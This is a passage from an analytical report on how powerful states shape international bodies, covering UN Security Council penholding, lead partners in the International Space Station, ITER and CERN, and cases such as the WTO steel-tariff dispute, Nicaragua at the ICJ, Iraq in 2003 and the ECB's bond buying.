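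The Council's three African members have made the most use of this advantage. Security Council Report describes their backing as a practical requirement for any decision on an African subject, and the P3 now consult them before negotiations begin. However, the Council has continued to renew sanctions on South Sudan even though the African members regularly abstain.

African members do not always want to be penholders. Some lack the staff, and sharing the role can require them to soften their positions to agree on a joint text. They may achieve more by advising the penholder privately. But Mozambique benefited from sharing the role with the United Kingdom on Central Africa in 2024. It reportedly helped win Russia's support for the Council's first formal statement on the region since 2019.

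A government whose country is under discussion can also resist a penholder, with help from a permanent member. Mali formally rejected France as penholder in March 2023, but other Council members did not replace France. That August, Russia vetoed a draft by France and the United Arab Emirates to renew sanctions on Mali, and the sanctions ended.

### Sharing the pen

Elected members have made the most visible progress by becoming co-penholders with one of the P3. Germany did this with the United Kingdom on Libya sanctions and Darfur in 2019, and such partnerships became more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. For example, the United States is now co-penholder on Haiti with a Latin American or Caribbean member.

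The P3 decide when to share drafting and with whom, and often choose members that already agree with them. The elected partner may have only a symbolic role. Several arrangements have also lapsed. France shared drafting on the Democratic Republic of the Congo with Sierra Leone in 2024 but has since drafted alone, and the United Kingdom went back to drafting alone on Colombia after Mexico left the Council. Security Council Report concludes that co-penholding has "not fundamentally altered" the distribution of drafting roles, and the figures support this.

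### Gaza and Afghanistan

In March 2024 the ten elected members jointly drafted resolution 2728, which called for a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan. It was the Council's first resolution to call for a ceasefire in that war, and the first on any subject with all ten as joint penholders. The United States allowed it to pass by abstaining, but the resolution had no noticeable effect on the fighting.

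The elected members wrote three more drafts on Gaza in 2024 and 2025. They agreed on each text and won 14 votes for it, including those of the other four permanent members, but the United States vetoed all three. Because the formal veto blocked these resolutions, a fairer distribution of drafting would not have changed the result.

China's success on Afghanistan went more clearly against American preferences. Japan had been penholder until it left the Council at the end of 2024, and China, Pakistan and South Korea all wanted to take over. China invited the other two to share the role, but the United States was wary of a Chinese penholder and began discussing a partnership with South Korea.

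In February 2025 the two sides circulated competing drafts to renew the UN mission in Afghanistan, one day apart. China held the Council's presidency that month, and members agreed that it should lead in merging them. Denmark joined China in this role when the presidency changed in March, and the Council adopted the combined text. By late 2025 China was sole penholder. The United States appears to have accepted this partly because China had not blocked a September resolution to create a larger force against gangs in Haiti.

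The United States could not stop China from taking over the Afghanistan file, so its influence over penholding has limits. But the file still went to a permanent member, and the elected members, who had led on Afghanistan since 2012, lost one of the few country files they regularly held.

### The case for permanent penholders

The P3 defend their role on practical grounds. Many conflicts last for decades, while elected members leave after two years, and resolutions on sanctions and peacekeeping have become long and technical. The British mission in New York has roughly 20 to 30 people working directly on the Council, while advisers to incoming elected members recommend 10 or 11. British officials also point out that not every elected member wants to draft resolutions and that China and Russia have shown little interest in doing so.

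The British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee accepted much of this argument. It heard complaints about P3 dominance but found little evidence that the United Kingdom treated other members unfairly. The committee is not a neutral judge of British diplomacy, but it did recommend that the government share each of its files with at least one elected member.

The argument about staff is convincing, since some small delegations decline the drafting role because they have too few staff. The argument about continuity is weaker, because elected members managed humanitarian issues in Syria from 2013 to 2023 by passing the file from one group to the next, and did the same with Afghanistan for more than a decade. Sievers and Daws consider the elected members' drafts precise and credible.

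The P3 also say that disputes among the great powers, not P3 drafting, cause the Council's divisions. The vetoes on Ukraine and Gaza support this claim, but it does not justify having the same three members write most of the texts on which the Council does agree.

Since 2014 the Council has repeatedly stated in writing that any member may be a penholder, and a 2023 note asks penholders to consult everyone early. Neither provision obliges the P3 to give up a file. Sievers and Daws think that a different system would probably require another note, and the Council adopts these by consensus. Portugal sought one in 2012 but gave up after nearly six months of negotiations. The P3 can therefore protect their informal privilege by refusing to agree to a change.

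## Lead partners in the International Space Station, ITER and CERN

Joint technical projects involve equipment, unlike the work of the IMF and the Security Council, which mostly produce loans and resolutions. A member that supplies the engines or owns the site can therefore affect the outcome without winning a vote. The lead partner is the member that manages the project, hosts it or supplies essential parts, though sometimes different members fill these roles.

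This section compares three long-running projects. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could be a practical source of energy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has inspired proposals for a "CERN for AI". It built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide.

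| | Space station | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All partners by consensus; failing that, NASA on technical matters | All members on the largest questions; otherwise votes weighted by contribution | Each member state has one vote |
| Largest payer | United States | European Union, about 45% | Germany, about 21% |
| Host | None, but the main control centres are in Houston and Moscow | France | Switzerland and France |
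| Critical parts | The United States and Russia supply and run most of them | All seven members supply them; the joint organisation assembles and runs them | The joint organisation owns and runs the accelerators |
| If the largest payer changes its mind | It can drop its own parts if Congress does not fund them | It cannot withdraw, because it is the host | It can refuse new money but has one vote |

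### NASA's lead role on the space station

In January 1984 President Reagan directed NASA, the American space agency, to build a space station and invited allies to take part. Russia joined after the other partners invited it in December 1993. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the present treaty, which dates from January 1998. The treaty names fifteen governments, but the eleven European countries count as one partner, so there are only five partners.

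The governments promised in the treaty's first article a "genuine partnership" under "the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". NASA is responsible for making the station's parts work together, setting general safety requirements and planning its operation. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal control over them and its own astronauts, but no partner can add a new module without American agreement.

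NASA also has a separate memorandum of understanding with each of the other space agencies, which puts it at the centre of every negotiation. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), the memorandum with the European Space Agency, sets out how the partners settle a disagreement about running the station:

1. A panel with one member from each agency tries to reach consensus.
2. If it fails, the question goes to a board of the same five agencies, which NASA chairs.
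3. If the board cannot agree in the time available, the NASA chair may decide.
4. A partner that still objects can ask for consultations. Until these settle the matter, it does not have to carry out the decision on its own modules.

The chair cannot use this procedure to decide political questions or change a partner's rights under the memorandum. The Russian version, NASA and RSA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), has the same procedure and gives examples of political questions, such as whether a proposed use of a module is peaceful.

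The third step gives NASA formal power that the United States has never had at the IMF, where it cannot approve an ordinary loan alone. How much the fourth step limits this power depends on the partner. Europe could refuse to carry out a decision in its own laboratory, but the laboratory needs electricity and cooling from the American side. Russia could refuse to carry out a decision in modules that keep the whole station in orbit.

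On the International Space Station, Europe and Japan each keep only 51% of the use of their own laboratories. NASA gets 46.7% of each and Canada 2.3%, in return for the power, robotics and other services they provide. NASA also has 76.6% of the electricity and other resources left over for research on the non-Russian side, compared with 12.8% for Japan, 8.3% for Europe and 2.3% for Canada. Russia keeps full use of its own modules and nearly all the resources it produces.

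Supplying an essential part does not guarantee a partner much power. Canada provided the robotic arm that assembled the station. Because the treaty classes this contribution as "essential", Canada must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment if Canada withdraws, and must hand over drawings, software and spare parts on request. The United States would have to pay compensation, but Canada could not threaten to take the arm out of service. The treaty puts no such duty on Russia, although the station depends on Russian equipment at least as much.

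### Dependence on Russia

The United States' dependence on Russia delayed the station early in its construction. Zvezda, the Russian module that contained the first permanent living quarters and the main engines, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late because the Russian government had not paid for it on time. NASA had begun work on a substitute for the engines, but the first crew still had to wait for Zvezda.

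Transport gave Russia more leverage. NASA grounded its space shuttles for more than two years after *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, so crews could travel only in Russian Soyuz capsules. The shuttle's retirement in July 2011 made NASA dependent on Soyuz again until May 2020, when the American company SpaceX first carried astronauts to the station. Between the mid-2000s and 2020, the price NASA paid for a Soyuz seat rose from about $21 million to more than $80 million.

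In 2000 Congress barred NASA from paying Russia for station services unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran to develop weapons. But the United States, the lead partner, could not run the station without Russia, a weaker partner. NASA needed Soyuz seats, so Congress made an exception in 2005 and later extended it several times.

Russia also prevailed in a dispute over who could visit the station. It had sold a seat to Dennis Tito, an American businessman, for about $20 million. NASA and the other partners objected that the station was still under construction and that Tito would be a distraction. Russia, which owned the rocket and the module where Tito would stay, would not back down, and the partners reluctantly accepted the visit days before his launch in April 2001.

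The dependence is mutual, since American solar panels produce most of the station's power and supply some of it to the Russian side. This helps explain why the partnership outlasted Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although the two countries stopped much of their other space cooperation. Russian officials said in 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but it has since committed to stay until at least 2028, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station*.

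Russia's leverage over NASA came from particular pieces of equipment, and it is shrinking as NASA replaces them. American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will steer the station into the ocean at the end of its life, a job that earlier plans gave to Russian spacecraft.

### Modules that NASA cancelled

The weaker partners had far less protection when NASA changed its own plans. The 1998 memoranda promised an American living module and rescue vehicle, which together would let the crew grow to seven. In 2001, facing a cost overrun of more than $4 billion, the Bush administration stopped work on the living module and moved to drop the rescue vehicle. The permanent crew stayed at three or fewer until 2009, and maintenance took up most of their time. Europe and Japan protested because they were building laboratories that needed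 people to work in them.

Japan was building a module to hold an American centrifuge for experiments on artificial gravity, in partial exchange for the launch of its own laboratory. NASA cancelled the module in 2005, after Japan had done much of the work.

Neither decision was an override, because the treaty makes each partner's financial obligations subject to the funding its government obtains. A partner with funding problems must notify and consult the others but does not need their consent. The clause applies equally to every partner, but it matters most when the others depend on the partner that is short of money. Russia's late delivery of the Zvezda module delayed the United States in the same way.

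### NASA and its Gateway partners

NASA planned Gateway, a small station orbiting the Moon, with most of the same partners but without Russia. Europe agreed to build a living module and a refuelling and communications module, Canada a robotic arm, and Japan life-support equipment. The United Arab Emirates later agreed to supply an airlock. In return, the partners' astronauts would get flights on NASA's lunar missions.

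In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cancel Gateway. Congress instead provided $2.6 billion for it that July, so for a time the partners' best protection was the disagreement between Congress and the administration. In March 2026 NASA nevertheless announced that it would pause Gateway in its current form and focus on a base on the Moon's surface. It offered to reuse some of the hardware and find other roles for the partners.

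The partners had no vote that could have stopped this. NASA was responsible for Gateway's first modules and for getting crews there, while the partners were contributing additions to a station that did not yet exist. A robotic arm designed for Gateway is of little use without it. On the International Space Station, by contrast, an American withdrawal would damage equipment already in orbit, and Russia could hurt the United States by refusing to cooperate.

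NASA depends on Europe for the module that gives Orion, the American capsule for lunar crews, its propulsion, power and air. As long as NASA uses Orion, European negotiators have something to bargain with over what replaces Gateway. A part inside the American transport system is much harder to drop than a place on Gateway, though two decades ago European governments might have thought the place on Gateway was the more valuable contribution because it was more visible.

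### Voting and hosting at ITER

ITER has seven members: the European Union (acting through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each. They signed the agreement in Paris in November 2006 for an initial term of 35 years, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*.

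The members govern ITER through a council. The treaty text in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts* requires unanimity for twelve kinds of decision, including the appointment of the director-general. On other questions, members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions. They must also agree unanimously on the details of the voting system, so Europe could not have imposed one that suited it.

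The effect of Europe's large share depends on the majority required. If votes matched contributions exactly, Europe would have five votes and each of the others would have one. If decisions needed more than half of the 11 votes, Europe would need only one ally and would have about 84% of the power on the Banzhaf index. If they needed two thirds, it would need three allies and have about 41%. On the twelve reserved subjects, its share would be one seventh, the same as India's.

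Europe has other advantages as the host. Decisions on safety, licensing and environmental protection require its agreement, and ITER must obey French nuclear law. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding together the reactor's vacuum vessel until ITER had answered questions about radiation shielding and other matters. The regulator has no seat on the council, yet it stopped a central part of the work, which no other member's domestic authorities could have done. It had good technical reasons, and there is no sign that France was using it to gain influence over the other members.

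Hosting also ties Europe to ITER. Now that the agreement has been in force for more than ten years, the other members may withdraw, although they must still pay their share of construction. The host may not withdraw. In the space station, by contrast, any partner, including the United States, can leave with a year's notice.

ITER's members mostly contribute parts instead of cash, through national bodies called domestic agencies. Several members often make the same kind of part. Europe and South Korea, for example, share the sections of the vacuum vessel, and six members made superconducting material for the magnets. Governments accepted higher costs and more delays so that their own industries could learn each technology. The arrangement also gives every member some ability to delay the others. Russia has stayed in ITER since invading Ukraine, and in early 2023 it delivered a large ring-shaped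 magnet that the reactor needed.

### The American departure and the fight over ITER's site

The United States was one of ITER's four founders, with the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan. In 1998 Congress lost patience with a design expected to cost about $10 billion and ordered an American withdrawal. The other three continued without it and in 2001 finished a smaller design expected to cost about half as much.

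President Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER. By then the design was settled, and the Americans came back as a minor partner. This is a rare case of the world's most powerful state leaving a joint project and later having to accept much of what the others had done in its absence. It did not use its departure to demand special rights, and it would have had trouble getting them because the project no longer needed it.

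The members then spent 18 months in deadlock over where to build the reactor. Europe proposed Cadarache in southern France, and Japan proposed Rokkasho in the north of its main island. At a meeting near Washington in December 2003, the United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported Europe. Many observers thought Washington was punishing France for opposing the Iraq war, though American officials said they preferred Rokkasho on technical grounds.

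In late 2004, European ministers said they were ready to start building ITER at Cadarache without Japan if they had to. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for major concessions. European officials promised to support a Japanese director-general, give Japanese companies part of Europe's share of the manufacturing and help pay for fusion research facilities in Japan. Japan would also supply a fifth of the staff while paying less than a tenth of the construction costs.

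Europe was the leading state here, and its threat to go ahead alone was an outside option of the kind Gruber describes. The threat was believable because Europe was willing to pay nearly half the cost and could count on China and Russia. But Japan got so much in return for giving up the site that some fusion scientists thought it had done better than the host. The United States had backed the losing site but, with a 9% share, could do little to change the outcome.

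The United States has affected ITER more effectively through its budget. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, Congress cut the planned American payment for the next year from $160 million to about $11 million. The agreement obliged the United States to contribute, but the other members had no practical way to make Congress pay on time. Construction continued, and American payments later resumed.

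### One vote and a fifth of the budget at CERN

CERN had twelve founding members in 1954 and now has 25. Under the treaty text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1960), each member has one vote on the Council, so Germany has 4% of the votes. Contributions, however, depend on national income. Germany pays the most, 21% of an annual budget of roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs, according to Womersley (2024), in *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project*.

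Some of CERN's financial rules shift influence towards governments that pay. A state normally has no vote on a supplementary programme it has not agreed to help fund. It loses its vote altogether if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless two thirds of the members let it keep voting. Under CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, members can also choose which programmes to join, as long as they take part in at least one from the basic programme, so a rich member can avoid costs without leaving.

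The approval of the LHC shows how far a large contributor's influence can exceed its vote. In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 member states were ready to approve the collider. Germany and the United Kingdom held out, arguing that France and Switzerland benefited most from hosting CERN and should pay more. The two hosts offered extra money, and the Council approved the LHC that December.

Two years later Germany announced that it would cut its payments because of the cost of reunification. The Council responded by reducing every member's contribution by between 7% and 10%, and CERN had to build the LHC with less money and more borrowing. The 1996 decision comes fairly close to an override, because CERN's management and several other members opposed the lower payments Germany wanted, and its one vote in 19 could not have produced the cut. But the United Kingdom also welcomed the savings, and other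 finance ministries probably did not mind.

Germany obtained better terms for a machine that the physicists and most governments already wanted, but it did not choose what CERN built. This influence is narrower than NASA's, because CERN's own staff design and run the accelerators and Germany has no equipment it could switch off.

### Germany and the next collider

The same conflict has returned over the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would occupy a 91-kilometre tunnel under France and Switzerland. The first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles and cost about €16 billion. Germany's research ministry, BMBF (2024), called the FCC "not affordable" at a meeting of German physicists in May 2024. It promised constant funding for CERN "at best", doubted that outside donors would fill the gap and asked CERN to prepare for a future without the machine.

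Germany's expected share was €4–5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. This would be 25–31% of the total, well above the 21% it pays now. If Germany refused and the others covered the cost in their usual proportions, each would pay about 27% more than its normal share. Three other members told the outlet that they were undecided.

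On 22 May 2026 in Budapest, the CERN Council named FCC-ee as its preferred next collider and asked management for a workable funding plan so that members could decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). *Regrouping for success*, an article by the Council's president, reports that the vote was unanimous (Fountas, 2026). Germany therefore voted for a strategy centred on a machine that its ministry had called unaffordable two years earlier.

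Germany gave up nothing in the vote, however, because it committed no government to pay. Fountas reports that some members, which he does not name, asked for more information for their national approval procedures. They will receive a written analysis of the options, but the Council did not support developing other machines in parallel. The agreed fallback is a reduced version of the same collider. In June the Council approved management's plans for a detailed design. A member hoping for a real alternative in 2028 will therefore find that CERN has spent the intervening years on the FCC. Elected members of the Security Council are in a similar position when they receive a text that others have already settled.

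Outside money may weaken Germany's position a little. The European Commission's draft budget includes €3 billion for the collider, and private donors, including former Google head Eric Schmidt's foundation, have pledged €860 million, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). The total is slightly less than Germany's expected share. But EU governments have to agree on the Commission's budget, and Germany is the largest contributor to that budget.

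In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still appealing to European governments not to retreat, and German doubts remained an obstacle (WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026)). The Council has shown that it can set CERN's direction despite Germany's lack of enthusiasm, but not yet that it can fund the collider without German money.

### Conditions that went with shared control

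Weaker partners had the most influence when they could withhold something the project needed. Russia could do this on the space station, and its partners gave way over Dennis Tito's flight and paid its prices for seats. Canada supplied an essential robotic arm but had signed away the right to remove it. The Gateway partners' equipment was essential only to a plan that NASA was free to abandon. At ITER, nearly every member makes something the reactor needs, which may be one reason why none of them dominates it.

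It also mattered that no member was willing to build the project alone, even if it could have. The United States could probably have built a space station by itself, but in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the programme. Bringing in Russia later that year helped to save it. The same year, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger American rival to the LHC (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The United States then helped pay for the LHC without becoming a member of CERN or getting a vote on its Council.

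Such conditions can change. China, which American law largely keeps out of joint work with NASA, has had crews on its own space station since 2021. In particle physics, by contrast, the government has left China's planned rival to the FCC out of its 2026–30 plan, and the project's leader, Yifang Wang, wants China to join the FCC instead, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions*. If CERN has not approved the FCC by 2029, Chinese physicists will try again to build their own collider. That gives European governments a reason to decide quickly, separate from CERN's voting rules.

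The third condition was that the results had little direct military value. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. ITER's members share much of what they learn about building the reactor. The space station was more sensitive because rockets and missiles use similar technology, so its treaty lets each partner withhold technical data that its national laws forbid it to share and restrict how the others use the data it does share. The partners could operate one station while keeping many of their designs from each other because the modules only had to fit together.

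Three projects are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially since all three conditions were present to some degree in each project. The sample also includes only projects that lasted. Gateway and the Super Collider suggest that a wider sample would contain more cases in which the largest partner pulled out. The United States was the largest member only of the space station, where American officials had both the chair's power to settle disagreements and most of the money.

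No member of the three projects could have gained a large and lasting advantage over the others by leaving with the results, so the partners' restraint was never tested by that temptation. A country that left ITER with everything it had learned would still be many years from a working power station, and physicists who find a new particle at CERN publish the discovery.

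## When international bodies have gone against their strongest members

At CERN, Germany has tolerated decisions it disliked, but they did it little harm. Other bodies have gone against a leading state on trade, war and money, and these cases are the best evidence that powerful states do not always get their way.

A decision against a state constrains it only if the state then acts differently from how it would have acted anyway. A government that loses in court can carry on as before, or it can stop for unrelated reasons. How the state treats the body afterwards also matters, because a court that loses its judges after ruling against a state cannot do so again.

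| Case | Decision | What the state did | How it treated the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, steel tariffs, 2003 | The American tariffs broke WTO rules | Lifted them early | Blocked the appointment of appeal judges |
| International Court of Justice, Nicaragua, 1986 | The United States broke international law and owed reparation | Ignored the judgment | Had ended its general acceptance of the Court's authority in 1985, while the case was pending |
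| Security Council, Iraq, 2003 | No resolution authorising war | Invaded | Returned for new resolutions within months |
| European Central Bank, 2012 and 2015 | Bond buying, against the objection of Germany's central bank | Took part in the purchases | Left the voting rules alone, though Germans sued |

### The steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of 8% to 30% on ten categories of imported steel, to last three years. WTO rules let a country temporarily protect an industry from a surge in imports if it shows that the surge was unforeseen and harmed the industry. The European Union and seven other members complained. A panel found in July 2003 that each tariff failed at least one legal requirement, according to *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The Appellate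 Body, the WTO's court of appeal, rejected some of the panel's reasoning but upheld its conclusion on 10 November.

The WTO can only let the winners of a dispute raise tariffs on the loser's goods; it cannot fine a member or change its laws. In the dispute over US steel tariffs, the EU had prepared $2.2 billion in tariffs on US goods for mid-December, according to PBS's *Bush Lifts Steel Tariffs to Avert Trade War* (2003), and Japan had threatened duties of $458 million, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Bush scraps steel tariffs* (2003). The European list included orange juice and farming equipment, as DW's *Avoids Trade War with EU by Ending Steel Tariffs* reports. The EU had chosen goods from states that mattered to Bush's re-election.

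Bush lifted all the steel tariffs on 4 December, 16 months early. In the White House's *Press Briefing by U.S. Trade Representative Robert Zoellick* (2003), Zoellick said the decision was "independent" of the European threat. He pointed out that the government had planned a midpoint review from the start. Steel prices were 15% to 30% higher than before the tariffs, and imports were at their lowest in a decade. The steelworkers' union did not believe him and accused Bush of giving in to "European blackmail" (SooToday, *USWA Condemns Lifting of Tariffs as "Capitulating to European Blackmail"*, 2003).

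The union was probably right about the timing. The official review came out in September, but Bush acted only when retaliation was days away. Zoellick put the tariffs' net cost to the American economy at $30 million, which gave Bush little reason to hurry. But the industry's recovery made the concession easier, and the ruling might have had less effect a year earlier. The United States also kept the tariffs for more than 20 of the planned 36 months and owed nothing for that period, because WTO remedies apply only to the future.

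The result also depended on which country brought the complaint. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. Two years later the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States has still not opened its market. Even large complainants may wait indefinitely if compliance needs a vote in Congress. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials again promised to confer with Congress about a case that Japan had won in 2001, on which they had already filed about 270 status reports.

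### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so one government can prevent an appointment. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016 and began blocking all appointments the next year. Terms expired one by one, and on 11 December 2019 there were no longer enough judges to hear a new appeal.

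Since 1995, a World Trade Organization panel's ruling has become binding unless every member agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals. An appealed ruling is suspended until the appeal is heard, so while the Appellate Body has no members to hear cases, any government that loses can avoid a binding result by appealing "into the void". *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) catalogues such appeals from 2020 to 2022, along with cases in which the parties used arbitration or chose not to appeal. Indonesia, for example, appealed into the void in December 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought against its restrictions on nickel exports.

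A second dispute over American steel tariffs has gone differently. President Trump imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, this time on grounds of national security. In December 2022, panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that the tariffs broke WTO rules. President Biden's administration replied that it did "not intend to remove" them and that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions (USTR, 2022). It appealed in January 2023, and USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* still lists Norway's case as pending. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, a law firm's client alert, notes that the deadlock means the rulings will not force the United States to change the tariffs.

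The missing judges are one difference between the two disputes. Another is that Washington seems to have cared more about protecting steel in 2018 than in 2003. The EU retaliated against the 2018 tariffs within weeks, without waiting for a ruling, and the tariffs stayed. In 2021 the Biden administration did let in a quota of European steel duty-free in exchange for a truce. So even a working Appellate Body might have failed to remove the tariffs, but it would have produced a final judgment and a legal right to retaliate.

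The United States objects that the Appellate Body's judges created obligations that members had never agreed to. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, American officials said they had identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). They have also argued that such rulings subject the country to rules that Congress never approved. Some other governments have shared parts of this criticism. But at the same meeting, 132 of the WTO's 166 members asked, for the 102nd time, to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused.

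Blocking the appointments was an exercise of formal power, because the consensus rule gives every member the same right to block. It is still evidence about informal dominance. Smaller countries have also lost cases they thought were wrongly decided, but none shut down the court for seven years against the wishes of four fifths of the members.

The United States still takes part in WTO disputes. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US appealed a ruling against its clean energy tax credits on the same day that it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. In November it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. A government can refuse only the first such request, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again, though it probably won't get a binding ruling.

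Other members have built a partial substitute in which participants promise to take appeals to arbitration. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, lists the EU, China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among those taking part, but not the United States. The arrangement keeps appeals working among many large traders, but it cannot constrain the United States, which caused the problem.

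### Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice

On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the rebels known as the contras. The Court has authority only over states that have accepted it. The United States had accepted it in 1946 and had promised six months' notice of any change. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect. The judges held it to the notice period and ruled in November 1984 that they could hear the case.

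On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. The Court continued without it and ruled in June 1986, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, that the United States had used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and infringed its sovereignty. Most of the main findings passed by twelve votes to three. The judges ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparation, in an amount they would set later if the two countries could not agree.

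The Macau Daily Times recounts that the Reagan administration said it would ignore the verdict. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras, and the funding went ahead. In October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. American military aid to the contras did end in 1988, but the causes were a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, opposition in Congress and a regional peace plan. The mining had also ended before the Court first ordered a stop to it in May 1984. The Senate had voted 84 to 12 against funding it a month earlier.

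Nicaragua never received reparation. It dropped the case in September 1991, under a new government that was friendly to Washington and needed American aid.

The year before the judgment, the United States used a letter in the Department of State's *Department of State Letter and Statement* (1985) to end the general acceptance of the Court's authority it had given in 1946. Other countries could still sue it there under some treaties, but it has since left several of these provisions too. In 2005, for example, it withdrew from one that had let Mexico and Germany bring cases about their citizens on death row.

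American officials had warned that the case could do "enormous harm" to the Court. In *The Impact of the Nicaragua Case on the Court and Its Role* (2012), Lori Damrosch, a professor at Columbia Law School, found this prediction overstated. Over the next 25 years, the rate at which states accepted the Court's authority held steady, and the Court received many more cases, particularly from developing countries. Damrosch thinks the worst effect was that the United States became less willing to use international courts at all. The Court could withstand this because it did not need American consent to appoint judges or hear other countries' disputes.

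### Iraq and the missing resolution

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of serious consequences. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain then sought a second resolution to authorise the use of force. Gifkins notes that France and Russia threatened to veto it and that the sponsors never put it to a vote. They withdrew it on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later.

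Even without the vetoes, the draft lacked the nine votes it needed to pass. Besides its sponsors, only Bulgaria firmly supported it. The sponsors needed five of the six undecided elected members, which were Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. All six had something to lose by annoying the United States. Chile was waiting for the American president to sign a free trade agreement, and more than three quarters of Mexico's exports went to the United States. Weeks of American and British lobbying still did not produce a majority. This counts against the idea that the United States can buy the votes it needs, though the six never had to commit themselves in public. Chile got its trade agreement in June, a month after Singapore, which had supported the war, got one.

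The Council's refusal did not stop the war, but it may have delayed the invasion by a few weeks, since the British prime minister, Tony Blair, badly wanted a resolution and Bush gave him time to look for one. Stone cites Iraq and the former Yugoslavia as cases in which the United States marginalised the Council when it would not support American policy. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because Russia would have vetoed it.

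In both cases, though, the same governments soon went back to the Council. It set up a UN administration for Kosovo in June 1999, the day the bombing stopped. In May 2003 it lifted the sanctions on Iraq and let the occupying powers spend Iraq's oil revenue. They could have occupied the country without this resolution, but few companies would have bought Iraqi oil without knowing who had the right to sell it.

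### The European Central Bank and the Bundesbank

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. Its members are the heads of those countries' central banks and the bank's six-member executive board. In 2012 it had 23 members with one vote each, so the president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had about 4% of the votes, although the Bundesbank would bear about 27% of any losses that the central banks shared.

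In September 2012 the ECB promised to buy the bonds of troubled euro governments without limit if they accepted a rescue programme. The Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, cast the only vote against. He considered the plan close to printing money for governments, which the EU treaties forbid. The promise calmed investors enough that the ECB never had to buy any bonds under it, so the Bundesbank's willingness to cooperate was never tested.

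In January 2015 the ECB decided to buy €60 billion of bonds a month, mostly government bonds, to raise very low inflation. Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, opposed this too, but the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that the majority was too large to need a vote. The Bundesbank then bought German government bonds as the programme required. This is the clearest change of conduct among these cases, because the institution that lost the argument helped to carry out the decision. It did win a concession that each national central bank would bear most of the risk on its own government's bonds, which left German taxpayers less exposed to an Italian default.

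The ECB overruled the Bundesbank in 2012, but on a policy that the German government was willing to accept. The treaties forbid members of the Governing Council to take instructions from governments, and Chancellor Merkel did not share Weidmann's opposition. She had good reason to welcome the ECB's promise, since the alternative was to ask the German parliament for larger rescue loans. If she had fought the decision as hard as Weidmann did, the outcome might have been different.

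German politicians and academics who opposed the ECB's purchases of government bonds sued, and in May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court told the Bundesbank to stop buying the bonds within three months unless the ECB showed that the purchases were proportionate. The EU's court had already approved them. The ECB supplied documents through the Bundesbank, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July. The purchases continued, and Germany did not try to get more votes at the ECB.

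Germany would have had trouble going any further. The treaties provide no way to leave the euro, and a new German currency would probably have risen sharply, making exports more expensive. In 2012 the Bundesbank also had claims of about €750 billion on the rest of the euro system, which had built up as money moved from southern Europe into German banks. Nobody knew how much of that money Germany would recover if the euro broke up.

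### Why courts and equal votes supply most of the cases

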